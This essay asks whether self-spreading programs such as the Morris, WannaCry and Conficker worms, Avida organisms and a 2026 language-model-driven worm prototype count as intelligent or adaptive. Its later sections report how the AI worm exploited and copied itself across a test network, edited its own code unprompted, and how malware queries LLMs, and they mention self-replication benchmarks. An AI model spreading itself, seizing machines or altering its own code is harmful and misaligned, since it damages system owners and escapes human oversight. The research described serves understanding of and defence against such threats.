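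The best reply is that the observer doesn't decide the fit. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but once we agree to measure a train's speed relative to the track, nobody can choose the answer. Some frames are also more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that we might select them by how well they predict or explain. Saying that AlphaGo's network aims to win lets us predict a great deal that no other short description would, whereas saying that the broken thermostat aims at 20 degrees adds nothing to the fact that its output never changes.

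Two people can make different predictions about the worm and both be right. Someone who counts its author as part of the system will expect a new version next week, while someone who considers only the code will expect the same attack tomorrow. They disagree only if they mean the same system by "the worm". Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

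### One goal can need very little knowledge

Even when a program clearly has a goal, its policy may be very simple. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example that we can picture as a robot on a row of five squares. The robot can try to move left or right, and it stays in place if the move fails. If it steps off either end, it returns to the centre.

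If the robot's only goal is to reach the centre eventually, it can head for the centre from wherever it is. As long as every move has some chance of working, it is certain to get there. Its designer doesn't need to know whether moves work 90 per cent of the time or 1 per cent, and nobody could find out by studying the policy. The worm, which repeatedly picks an address and attacks it, will likewise eventually find a vulnerable machine if one is within reach, whether such machines are common or rare.

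Now suppose the robot has to visit one of the end squares and then return to the centre on the next move. A robot that always moves left will succeed if its step outward from the left end works the first time. If leftward moves work 90 per cent of the time and rightward moves 60 per cent, always moving left succeeds with probability 0.9 and always moving right with 0.6. The best policy now depends on how the world works, so if the robot follows it, we can tell from its choice which direction is more reliable.

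### Many goals require a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind, which bears on an old dispute in AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world without representing it. Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

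They make several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment, and it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- We can give the agent any goal that consists of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
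- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, an investigator who knows only the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose P is 0.7 and the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success, so δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of up to 101. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurate the model in its policy must be, even if the agent often fails.

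The proof works by offering the agent bets. If a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time, an investigator who doesn't know this figure can estimate it by giving the agent a choice between two goals. The agent must turn either a blue switch or a red switch, then press the button ten times. Blue succeeds if the door opens at most six times, and red succeeds if it opens more than six times. Red has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a good agent chooses it. If the investigator raises the limit from six to seven, blue has a 62 per cent chance, and the agent chooses blue instead. The investigator can infer from this change that the door opens about seven times in ten, although the agent never stated a probability. Repeating this for every action in every state would reveal the whole model.

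Real agents fail completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent had goals it always failed at, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents could handle longer goals. Cifuentes later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. He also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

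The result that "general agents contain world models" is weaker than it may sound. *World model* has many meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is in the agent's policy, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. Brooks could still be right that designers don't need to build in a model, but a program that becomes competent at enough multi-step goals must have acquired the information somehow.

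### Why the theorem doesn't apply to a worm

Our worm doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It has a single built-in goal, so an investigator can't offer it bets and see which it prefers. Even if its attack has many steps, such as finding a machine, breaking in, making a copy and starting it, completing one long sequence isn't competence at many different goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent must achieve its goals with its next action, its policy can be optimal without containing any information about the probabilities.

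The worm's code contains some knowledge, since the attack works only because its author understood one flaw in detail. Someone studying the code could learn about that flaw, but little else about how the network responds. Richens and colleagues argue that the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 shows only that a controller's policy is deterministic. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, so on their reading the theorem doesn't show that even a simple controller must contain a model of what it controls.

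A single-purpose program can have a world model. A chess engine has only one goal, but it contains the rules of chess and uses them to calculate what could happen next. Having a model also does not make a program general. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no goal.

"General" also has a limited meaning in the theorem. It covers many goals in one environment, whereas universal intelligence covers every environment a computer could simulate. An agent that could reach every goal in a single small maze would qualify as general. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two lamps always go on and off together because one controls the other. An agent can pursue many goals knowing only that the lamps change together, but if someone cuts the wire between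 them, the agent needs to know which lamp controlled the other.

The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, so a fixed policy could contain everything the agent needs to know. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings nobody can learn an accurate enough model beforehand. They conclude that an agent in those settings will have to learn partly while it acts, and that it can learn only as fast as it can interact with its surroundings.

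## How far does ordinary self-propagating code adapt?

The worm in the previous section had one attack and repeated it. Real worms and viruses often behave differently on different machines, and some families have changed a great deal over the years. To tell whether the programs themselves adapted, we need to know what changed, what caused the change, and what range of circumstances the programs could handle.

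### Responses written in advance

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet. Within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the network's roughly 60,000 computers, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

The Morris worm's behavior depended on what it found on each machine. Several copies would slow a machine down and attract attention, so the worm checked for an existing copy and normally didn't add another if it found one. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, explains that he therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

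Morris underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. A machine checked 70 times a day would gain about ten extra copies a day. Copies died only when the machine shut down, typically every week or two, so 70 to 140 could build up by then. Many machines around the country crashed. A program that learned from its results might have changed the ratio to one in seven thousand, but Morris had fixed the worm's ratio at one in seven beforehand. Morris himself noticed the mistake, and he and a friend sent out a message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

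The worm's range was narrow too. It relied on flaws in operating systems based on the Berkeley version of Unix, as the computer scientist Eugene Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* names only two kinds of computer that the worm checked for copies of itself, the Sun-3 and the VAX.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was more selective. It spread widely among Windows computers but sabotaged machinery only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, which matched that at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Its developers had supplied the description of the target, so the worm needed no judgement of its own to pick out the right computers. If the plant's engineers had switched to very different equipment that did the same job, Stuxnet would not have sabotaged it, because the code identified the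 equipment by its configuration rather than its purpose.

The WannaCry worm, which encrypted files and demanded payment, spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. It depended on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The worm could not use the flaw on patched computers, and it had no way to look for another flaw.

Each copy of WannaCry also checked whether a certain web address was active, and stopped if it was. When a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, the outbreak slowed dramatically. A person in the worm's position might have realised that the check was now stopping the spread and skipped it. The copies kept running the check, and the altered versions that appeared within days were made by people.

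All three worms adapt in the weak sense of choosing among responses they already have. This can make a program quite robust. Spafford (1994) notes in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* that many viruses cope with disk errors, a lack of storage and different versions of an operating system better than most commercial software does. (A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to other programs.) But programmers had to foresee each kind of problem, so the programs show little of what Chollet calls broad generalisation.

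### New appearance, same behaviour

A *polymorphic* virus makes copies that look different from itself but do the same things. Spafford describes these structural changes as random and says that the pattern of alteration is "ultimately a human product". The changes are not adaptation in the sense used here, because they don't alter the virus's behaviour or respond to its circumstances.

A mathematical model by Spinellis (2002) shows how a program can change in every generation without becoming able to do anything new. The virus in the model has three parts: a rule, a counter, and a record of whether it has found a solution to a logic problem. To produce the next generation, the rule copies itself unchanged, tests the counter's current value as a possible solution, and adds one to the counter.

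In his example, the problem is to make the statement "(A or B) and not A" true. The counter's last binary digit stands for A and the digit before it stands for B, with 1 meaning true.

| Generation | Rule | Counter | Solution found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | f | 0 | No |
| First | f | 1 | No |
| Second | f | 2 | No |
| Third | f | 3 | Yes |
| Fourth | f | 4 | Yes |

The number 2 is 10 in binary, which makes B true and A false, so the rule finds the solution when it produces the third generation from the second. No two generations are identical, and together they solve a small problem. But the rule included the method of trying every possibility in order from the start, and the solution doesn't help the virus reproduce. Someone who saw only the changing copies could easily overestimate how much the virus had learned.

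### Conficker's authors

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, gained new abilities. By the following April it had five main versions. The first spared computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. The second, in December, dropped this exemption and could spread in more ways.

Copies of the Conficker worm regularly checked for updates from their authors. Early in 2009, companies and researchers formed a group to block these updates. The authors were clearly following what the defenders did, and in March they released a version that made blocking much harder. Without updates, a copy of the first version would have kept behaving as it had in November 2008.

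The March version also could not spread. It reached only machines that already had an earlier version, and its developers restored the ability to spread in April. Natural selection among copies could hardly have produced the March version, because a variant that doesn't copy itself leaves no descendants. People can decide to stop their code from spreading for a month, perhaps because they have enough machines and would rather keep control of them.

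Conficker and the people who wrote it could learn and plan if we treat them as one system, but that isn't evidence that the worm itself could do either.

### Spafford's nine properties of life

Viruses also had families of variants long before Conficker. By 1994 some viruses for the IBM PC had more than a dozen variants. Some variants differed by only two or three instructions, and others differed in what they did and how they reproduced. Spafford tested viruses against nine properties of life from a list by J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, including the ability to evolve. He denied that viruses evolve because he attributed the differences between variants to programmers.

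| Property | Do computer viruses have it? |
|---|---|
| Being a pattern rather than a particular object | Nearly, if a computer's memory counts as space |
| Self-reproduction | Apparently, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | Yes |
| Metabolism | No, the computer uses the energy |
| Interaction with the environment | Yes |
| Parts that depend on one another | Yes, but a virus still works after someone takes it apart and reassembles it |
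| Stability when the environment changes | Yes |
| Ability to evolve | No |
| Growth | Yes, infected systems were roughly doubling every year |

Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive and that no improvement could make them alive unless we drastically changed what we mean by "life".

He objects that a virus is like the blueprints for a photocopier, because somebody else has to build the photocopier before it can copy them. But biological viruses also depend on the cells they infect to copy them, and biologists disagree about whether biological viruses are alive. His objection about metabolism is stronger, since most computers of the time used the same amount of energy whether they were running a virus, a game or nothing.

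Evolution matters most for intelligence, because it could improve a program in ways no one had thought of. Spafford knew of one case that came close, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus combined to form new infections, but the offspring usually could not reproduce. He thought someone might write a virus that evolved, but that it would probably be bigger than the operating system it ran on. That estimate assumes the virus itself must contain the mechanisms of evolution. If the environment supplies the copying errors and the competition, a very short program can evolve.

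### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray created such an environment, called Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a program that copied itself and ran it on a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software, where copies could contain errors. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs competed for memory and processor time and evolved into varieties that included parasites. The parasites, which Ray had not written, had lost the code for copying themselves and used a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy.

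Avida, a later system, also rewards programs for doing calculations. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution can produce something complicated. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of those instructions were for self-copying and the rest did nothing.

When a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another, and the copy sometimes gained or lost an instruction. Together, these changes averaged about one error in every four or five copies of the original program. Each new copy replaced its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours, so the population stayed the same size and programs that copied themselves faster tended to spread.

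A program could speed itself up by performing any of nine logical functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, with strings of four digits, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32, but only if all 32 digits were right. The rewards multiplied, so a program with two of the simplest functions and EQU ran 128 times as fast as it would have without them.

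Lenski and colleagues ran the experiment with different sets of rewards.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 experiments of ten populations each. Each experiment removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and together they covered every function and every pair. EQU evolved in at least one population in every experiment, so no particular simpler function was necessary. The difference between 46 and 34 per cent could easily be chance. But when none of the simpler functions was rewarded, EQU never evolved, even though those populations produced more different programs on average, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million.

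In one successful lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU first appeared after 111 steps, counting each generation with at least one mutation as a step. The program then had 60 instructions, 35 of which were necessary for EQU, meaning that replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed it. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so evolution had assembled most of EQU from parts that were already useful for something else.

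The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting code. Yet when Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the program that could do EQU, it lost EQU. A programmer might have made the same sacrifice deliberately, but in Avida it was luck that one of the two programs produced the right mutation before its line died out.

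The population adapted without anyone writing the solution. A program with EQU also gives the right answer for pairs of strings that none of its ancestors received, so it generalises within that one task. But it runs the same instructions throughout its life. If the researchers started rewarding some other function, it would keep computing EQU, and any improvement would have to come from mutations in its descendants.

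People also supplied more than the table suggests, because they chose nine functions of increasing difficulty and rewarded the harder ones more, which amounts to a curriculum leading to EQU. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck", and answer that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features need useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer in biology, but the result is weaker evidence of the population's intelligence because the population needed the curriculum.

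According to Lenski and colleagues, ordinary computer viruses don't evolve in this way because they need direct intervention to mutate, while copying in Avida is imperfect by design. Avida's language also tolerates mutations better than an ordinary programming language would. An everyday computer copies files almost perfectly, and a random change to a working program is far more likely to break it than to improve it.

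### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Ray and Avida's creators had to write the first self-copying program themselves. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether one could arise from random code. It used an extended version of BF, the minimal language Legg and Veness used for their intelligence test.

Researchers filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, they joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite any part of itself, and then split it in two again. They did not reward programs for copying themselves or for anything else.

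Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Few of them can have been there from the start, because they took over in only three of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutations as with them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

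Two of the eight researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, later helped cast doubt on this explanation. In 2024 the team could recognise self-copying programs only after they had taken over the soup. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-copying directly by running each program repeatedly next to random bytes and checking whether most of it survived five rounds of copying. The researchers could then compare the soup with methods that generated programs at random.

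| Source of the programs | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the distance between matching positions in neighbouring programs. Random generation therefore found self-copying programs much faster than interaction did, but only when the mixture of bytes was right. With all bytes equally likely, it was about six times slower.

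The same was true when Knierim and colleagues changed existing programs gradually instead of generating new ones. When each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing at each step, the best mixture needed 1.9 million tests and the uniform one needed 950 million. They chose the good mixtures knowing how the language worked, so the searches that beat the soup were not entirely blind. Still, they seem right to conclude that interaction is "not an unusually powerful search operator", since a simple change to the odds sped up the search more than interaction did.

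A self-copying program could spread only through interaction, because a program that mutates by itself never writes on its neighbours. Spreading could lead to further improvement. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the population often adapted without anyone writing the programs or rewarding them, as early self-copying programs gave way to later ones that could copy whole blocks of memory.

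Whether self-copying programs appear depends heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a very simple language, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. In their version of Forth, by contrast, a single byte could copy itself. Self-copying alone is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, because it can take almost no code and, in a suitable language, can arise by accident.

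### Does evolution itself learn?

If an Avida population can discover EQU, perhaps evolution is a form of learning. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made this idea precise in 2009. He treats an organism as a rule that gives a response in each circumstance, and compares it with an ideal rule that gives the best one. The organism's performance is

performance = Σ P(x) × r(x) × f(x),

where P(x) is the probability of circumstance x, r(x) is the organism's response and f(x) is the ideal one. Responding counts as +1 and not responding as −1, so each product is +1 if the organism does the right thing and −1 if it doesn't. In each generation, mutation produces some variants of the current rule, and selection picks among them using only their estimated performance.

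Suppose an organism should respond only when two signals, A and B, are both present, and all four combinations of the signals are equally likely. An organism that always responds is right in one case out of four, which gives it a performance of −0.5. A mutant that responds whenever A is present is right in three cases, for a performance of 0.5. A descendant of that mutant that also requires B is right in all four, for a performance of 1. Each mutation improves performance, so selection can reach the ideal rule one step at a time.

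Suppose an organism should respond when an odd number of twenty signals are present. Any rule that ignores even one of the signals is right exactly half the time, because the ignored signal is as likely to make the total odd as even. Its performance is 0 however close it is to the ideal, so selection can't favor the rules that are closer. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are not *evolvable*, meaning that the number of generations or organisms required grows too fast as the number of signals increases. A learning program that can examine individual examples can work out the rule with simple algebra.

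In Valiant's theory, evolution learns, but it can't learn some things that other methods can. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had a similar difficulty, because a program that could almost perform EQU got no reward.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, defines intelligence more broadly, following William James, as the ability to reach the same end by different means. He finds it in cells and tissues as well as brains. In one of his group's experiments, tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and nostrils were in the wrong places still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs took unusual paths to roughly the right places. In 2023, Levin and Richard Watson argued that evolving populations can also have collective intelligence.

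Blaise Agüera y Arcas likewise sees life and intelligence as continuous. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future and argues that larger intelligences form when smaller ones combine. The primordial soup is one of his main examples.

A later experiment by Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, weakens the soup's support for this argument. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces of code in too long a series of combinations. Even with a limit of two, self-copying programs still appeared, only somewhat later, though the limits stopped them from taking over. The first ones therefore didn't need a long history of combination. Knierim and colleagues still think living things gain a great deal from combining genes, but say the soup is not a good model of how they do it.

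The usual objection to calling evolution intelligent is that it has no foresight. Richard Dawkins called natural selection a blind watchmaker because it favours what works now and can't favour a harmful change for its later benefits. The harmful mutation that preceded EQU is consistent with this, since selection acted against it.

Learning doesn't require foresight. Training a neural network counts as learning, even though it has no plan for what the network will need later, so evolution could learn without foresight too. But evolution's lack of foresight does mean that it doesn't plan, which is a good reason not to call it intelligent if planning is part of what we mean by the word.

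A better objection is that evolution doesn't use what worked on one problem to solve another. In Avida, the mutation that first produced EQU also removed at least one of the program's older functions in 20 of 23 populations. Lenski and colleagues didn't test whether a population with EQU would evolve an unrelated function faster than a fresh one.

Other simulations provide some evidence of transfer. In 2008, Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits while repeatedly changing the goal, but built every goal from the same smaller parts. The populations then adapted quickly to new goals made from those parts. This is real transfer, but only to problems that share a structure with earlier ones. People can transfer learning much further, as when someone who has learned a card game then finds it easier to understand an auction.

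Evolution is also very inefficient by Chollet's standard. A population in Avida tried about 12 million different programs on average, and more than half of the populations failed to find EQU, which Lenski and colleagues could write by hand in 19 instructions. The comparison is unfair to evolution because the researchers already knew logic and programming, but even with a generous allowance for that, populations seem to learn slowly.

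This dispute matters much less to how we should judge a single copy. In Valiant's theory, a single organism is one of the rules that evolution tries out, and the learning happens in the lineage. Levin would credit a copy with whatever it can do when something gets in its way. A tadpole's tissues can form a normal face by a new route, but the first program to perform EQU could no longer do so if any of 35 instructions was missing.

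Agüera y Arcas thinks a copy might have a tiny amount of intelligence if its code in some way anticipates what will happen to it. A few bytes that copy themselves anticipate little more than having somewhere to write. Someone who denies that evolution is intelligent would say the copy has no intelligence at all. But both would expect a single copy of WannaCry to keep failing on a patched computer.

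## What changes when a worm carries a language model?

Unlike WannaCry, a worm that could examine each computer and work out its own attack could try another method if the computer was patched. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype of such a worm, which they built at the University of Toronto and elsewhere and released on an isolated network. They have withheld the code, the name of the language model and much of the design to make the worm harder to copy, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

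### Encoded and generated logic

Guan and colleagues say that older worms use *encoded logic*. Programmers write the attack beforehand, and it works only if the target matches their assumptions. Some of these worms carry many attacks, but they can only try them in turn. With *generated logic*, a language model devises an attack for each machine from what the worm has found there, and revises the attack if it fails.

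A worm that carries a language model can examine each target and devise an attack for it, instead of relying only on exploits written in advance. Patching a flaw makes the prewritten exploit for it useless, but a worm with a model can look for another way in.

The prototype uses both kinds of logic. Its harness runs a fixed series of stages, gives the model written guidance, and handles routine jobs with ordinary code. It also stops the model from persisting with an approach that keeps failing. The model does what the programmers couldn't do beforehand, such as working out what is probably wrong with a particular machine.

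### Fifteen runs of seven days

The test network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers had planted at least one known kind of weakness in each. They ran the worm fifteen times for seven days each, starting from a single machine and without human help. They counted a machine as exploited when the worm gained administrator control of it.

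| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Machine exploited | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Working copy installed | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm exploited 70 per cent of the machines on the network, or 23.1 on average. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure, but 73.8 per cent is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

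Copies made further copies, for about five generations in an average run and seven in the longest chains. The worm took around five days to reach half the network, longer than some older worms took to spread across the world, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model.

The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the worm can install it on captured machines that have one. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to the machines running the model. To save hardware, however, Guan and colleagues provided a shared pool of processors for the main runs. They tested installing the model separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power therefore combines the results of two experiments.

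### Why most attempts failed

The worm succeeded in only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a machine. In two thirds of the failures, it identified the right weakness and chose a suitable approach, but the model made mistakes in carrying it out, usually in the code it wrote. In another quarter, the worm identified the right kind of weakness but couldn't find the part of the machine that had it. When it failed to identify any real weakness, it had often invented one or focused on something harmless.

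The worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had a 44 per cent chance of success, a second attempt after each failure would raise the share of exploited machines to 1 − 0.56² = 69 per cent, very close to the actual figure. The real chances varied a good deal between types of weakness. A different copy of the worm could make the second attempt, and the model might well generate a different approach, since its output varies between runs.

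### How wide is its range of tasks?

The prototype can do much more than WannaCry. It handled several operating systems and two broad classes of weakness. The first is documented flaws in particular programs, for which instructions are often published. The second is general mistakes, such as a badly configured service, which take a different form on each machine. The worm identified the documented flaws in 80 per cent of attempts and the general mistakes in 83 per cent. Its success rates in exploiting them, averaged over machines, were 52 and 55 per cent.

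The second class is better evidence of generalisation, because there was no ready-made solution to look up. But the researchers took the weaknesses from standard catalogues of common problems, and the model had probably read about most of them in training. In Chollet's terms, that suggests local rather than broad generalisation. The worm also did worse at tasks the model's training text probably covered less, such as running Windows machines with typed commands.

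All of this belongs to one domain, so the worm seems to fit alongside a self-driving car in the second degree of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which is mastery of a closely related set of tasks.

The harness may also make the worm look more general than it is. Guan and colleagues added parts to the harness to handle failures they had seen during development. If those failures came from the same machines later used in the test, the researchers, not the worm, did some of the adapting. Running the worm on a network built by another team would test this, much as ARC Prize tried its harnesses on games their builders hadn't seen.

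### Can it learn from new information?

David Lie, a Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved in the study, says earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions. He said of the prototype, "because this is AI powered, it can learn" (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

The best evidence for this comes from three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When the worm reached a machine with one of these flaws, its harness could retrieve public information about the flaw and add it to the model's prompt. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 per cent.

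This is learning within a prompt, and the documents may explain most of the worm's success. For two of the flaws, the worm needed only one document with public instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. By Chollet's measure, a learner that receives most of the solution needs to generalise little. The worm still had to fit the instructions to a particular machine, which WannaCry couldn't have done. But it didn't discover the flaws, and it didn't have to search the open internet, because the network was isolated.

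### What do the copies remember?

The model's weights stay fixed, so any lasting learning has to be stored outside them. The harness saves findings as text, including what the worm has tried on each machine and what happened. Copies also share some discoveries, such as passwords, and a new copy starts with a list of the remaining machines. One copy can therefore use what another learned, even after the other copy is gone. In Avida, by contrast, an improvement passes only from a program to its descendants.

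Most of these notes are about one network. If the researchers moved the worm to a second company after a week, the passwords would be useless, and the model would not have improved at writing code. A human intruder would probably have become more skilled in that time. Notes about methods could help a little, but each run of this experiment started afresh, so it couldn't show whether experience on one network improves performance on the next.

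Several times, the worm also edited its own code after a failure, though nobody had told it to improve itself. Editing its code is closer to a lasting change of policy than writing a note about a password is. Guan and colleagues placed their containment measures outside the machines the worm could control. They checked its results by examining the machines directly, since a program that can edit itself may also produce unreliable records.

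### Who chooses the goal?

Unlike the simple worm with one attack, a worm that carries a language model can adapt by itself, so it counts as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. If someone fixes the flaw it is trying to exploit, it can detect the failure and look for another weakness without its author's help.

The worm's designers chose its purpose, which is to take over as many machines as possible, and fixed the order of the stages. The worm can choose which weakness to investigate and when to abandon a plan, but these are choices about how to spread. Conficker's creators once chose to stop their worm from spreading for a while. If a worm with a language model made that choice itself because it had formed some other aim, it would be choosing goals in a much stronger sense.

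### Model, harness or worm?

The language model inside the worm has no such restriction. It is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its weights, and Guan and colleagues used it without further training. Someone else could put the same weights in a different harness and use them to summarise novels or answer customers' letters. Guan and colleagues suggest their approach could help with medical research or the search for sustainable energy.

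A program can contain a broad model and still be narrow. The worm's makers wrote prompts that are all about spreading, so the worm uses the model only for that, even though the model can do much more.

| | The model by itself | The worm | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Many domains | Spreading through many kinds of machine | Spreading through one flaw |
| New information | Whatever is in the prompt | Public documents and its own findings | Almost none |
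| What lasts | Nothing after the prompt is gone | Notes, shared passwords, some changes to its code | Nothing learned |
| Goal | Set by each user | Set by its makers | Set by its makers |

Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success mostly to its harness. Earlier evaluations had found small models too weak for this kind of work, but Guan and colleagues argue that the binding constraint is harness design, "not raw model capability". They think a small model can often reason well enough but lacks specialised knowledge, which the harness can supply. For example, the model kept making errors when it had to manage the whole process of copying the worm to a new machine. With ready-made code for the routine parts, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had exploited.

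Their own results suggest that the model is also a constraint. Faulty execution caused most of the failed attacks, which they attribute to the small model's limits, and they expect better models to make fewer such errors. So although a better harness made the prototype possible, a better model might now improve it more than further changes to the harness would.

Whichever part limits the worm, its breadth seems to come mainly from the model. The model could still discuss law or cooking without the harness, while the harness alone could do only what its programmers had written. The harness does, however, turn much of the model's breadth into successful action.

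### Malware that calls a language model

Criminals and governments have also begun to use malware that queries a language model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes four examples. Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos described another, CLOSEDQUORUM, in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

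| Malware | What the model contributed | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to collect system details and documents | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Help in searching an infected machine for more secrets | Used in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's code, meant to evade antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Short programs to search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
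| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice of the next step from a fixed menu | Never seen running against a live target |

We can judge how much the model contributed by asking what would change if a programmer replaced it with a fixed list of commands. In PROMPTSTEAL, this would probably change very little. Google attributes PROMPTSTEAL to APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, and calls it the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. But the prompts specified what to collect and where to put it, so a programmer could have written the commands in advance. The malware also ran the model's commands without checking them.

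PROMPTFLUX resembles older viruses that changed their appearance but not their behaviour. One version asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire code every hour while keeping the same functions. It also tried to copy itself to shared and removable drives, somewhat like a worm. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group found unfinished features, including a self-updating function that the malware's author had disabled, and judged that PROMPTFLUX couldn't yet compromise a victim's network.

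CLOSEDQUORUM gives its models more control but few options. It asks four commercial models to vote on whether to steal data, inject code or make sure it stays on the machine. However capable the models are, they can't choose any other action. The malware breaks ties by a fixed order of preference among the models. Talos says it needs no further commands from a person. Its researchers confirmed from the code that this procedure should work, but the copy they found had placeholders where the passwords for the models should have been.

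John Hultquist of Google, quoted by the news site Assured (2025), called most of the malware in Google's report experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". That description seems fair for the 2025 examples, and CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't change it much. The model plays a smaller role in all of these programs than in the Toronto worm.

Models have contributed more when people were operating them. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. An agent based on Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people intervened at only four to six decision points. The agent was not a worm, but the campaign shows that a language model can do much of an intruder's work.

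### Can a model copy itself without a purpose-built worm?

The Toronto worm had a harness designed to spread it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether general-purpose models have the skills to replicate themselves. Its benchmark, RepliBench, divides self-replication into parts, such as buying computing power, obtaining a model's weights, and setting up a copy that keeps running.

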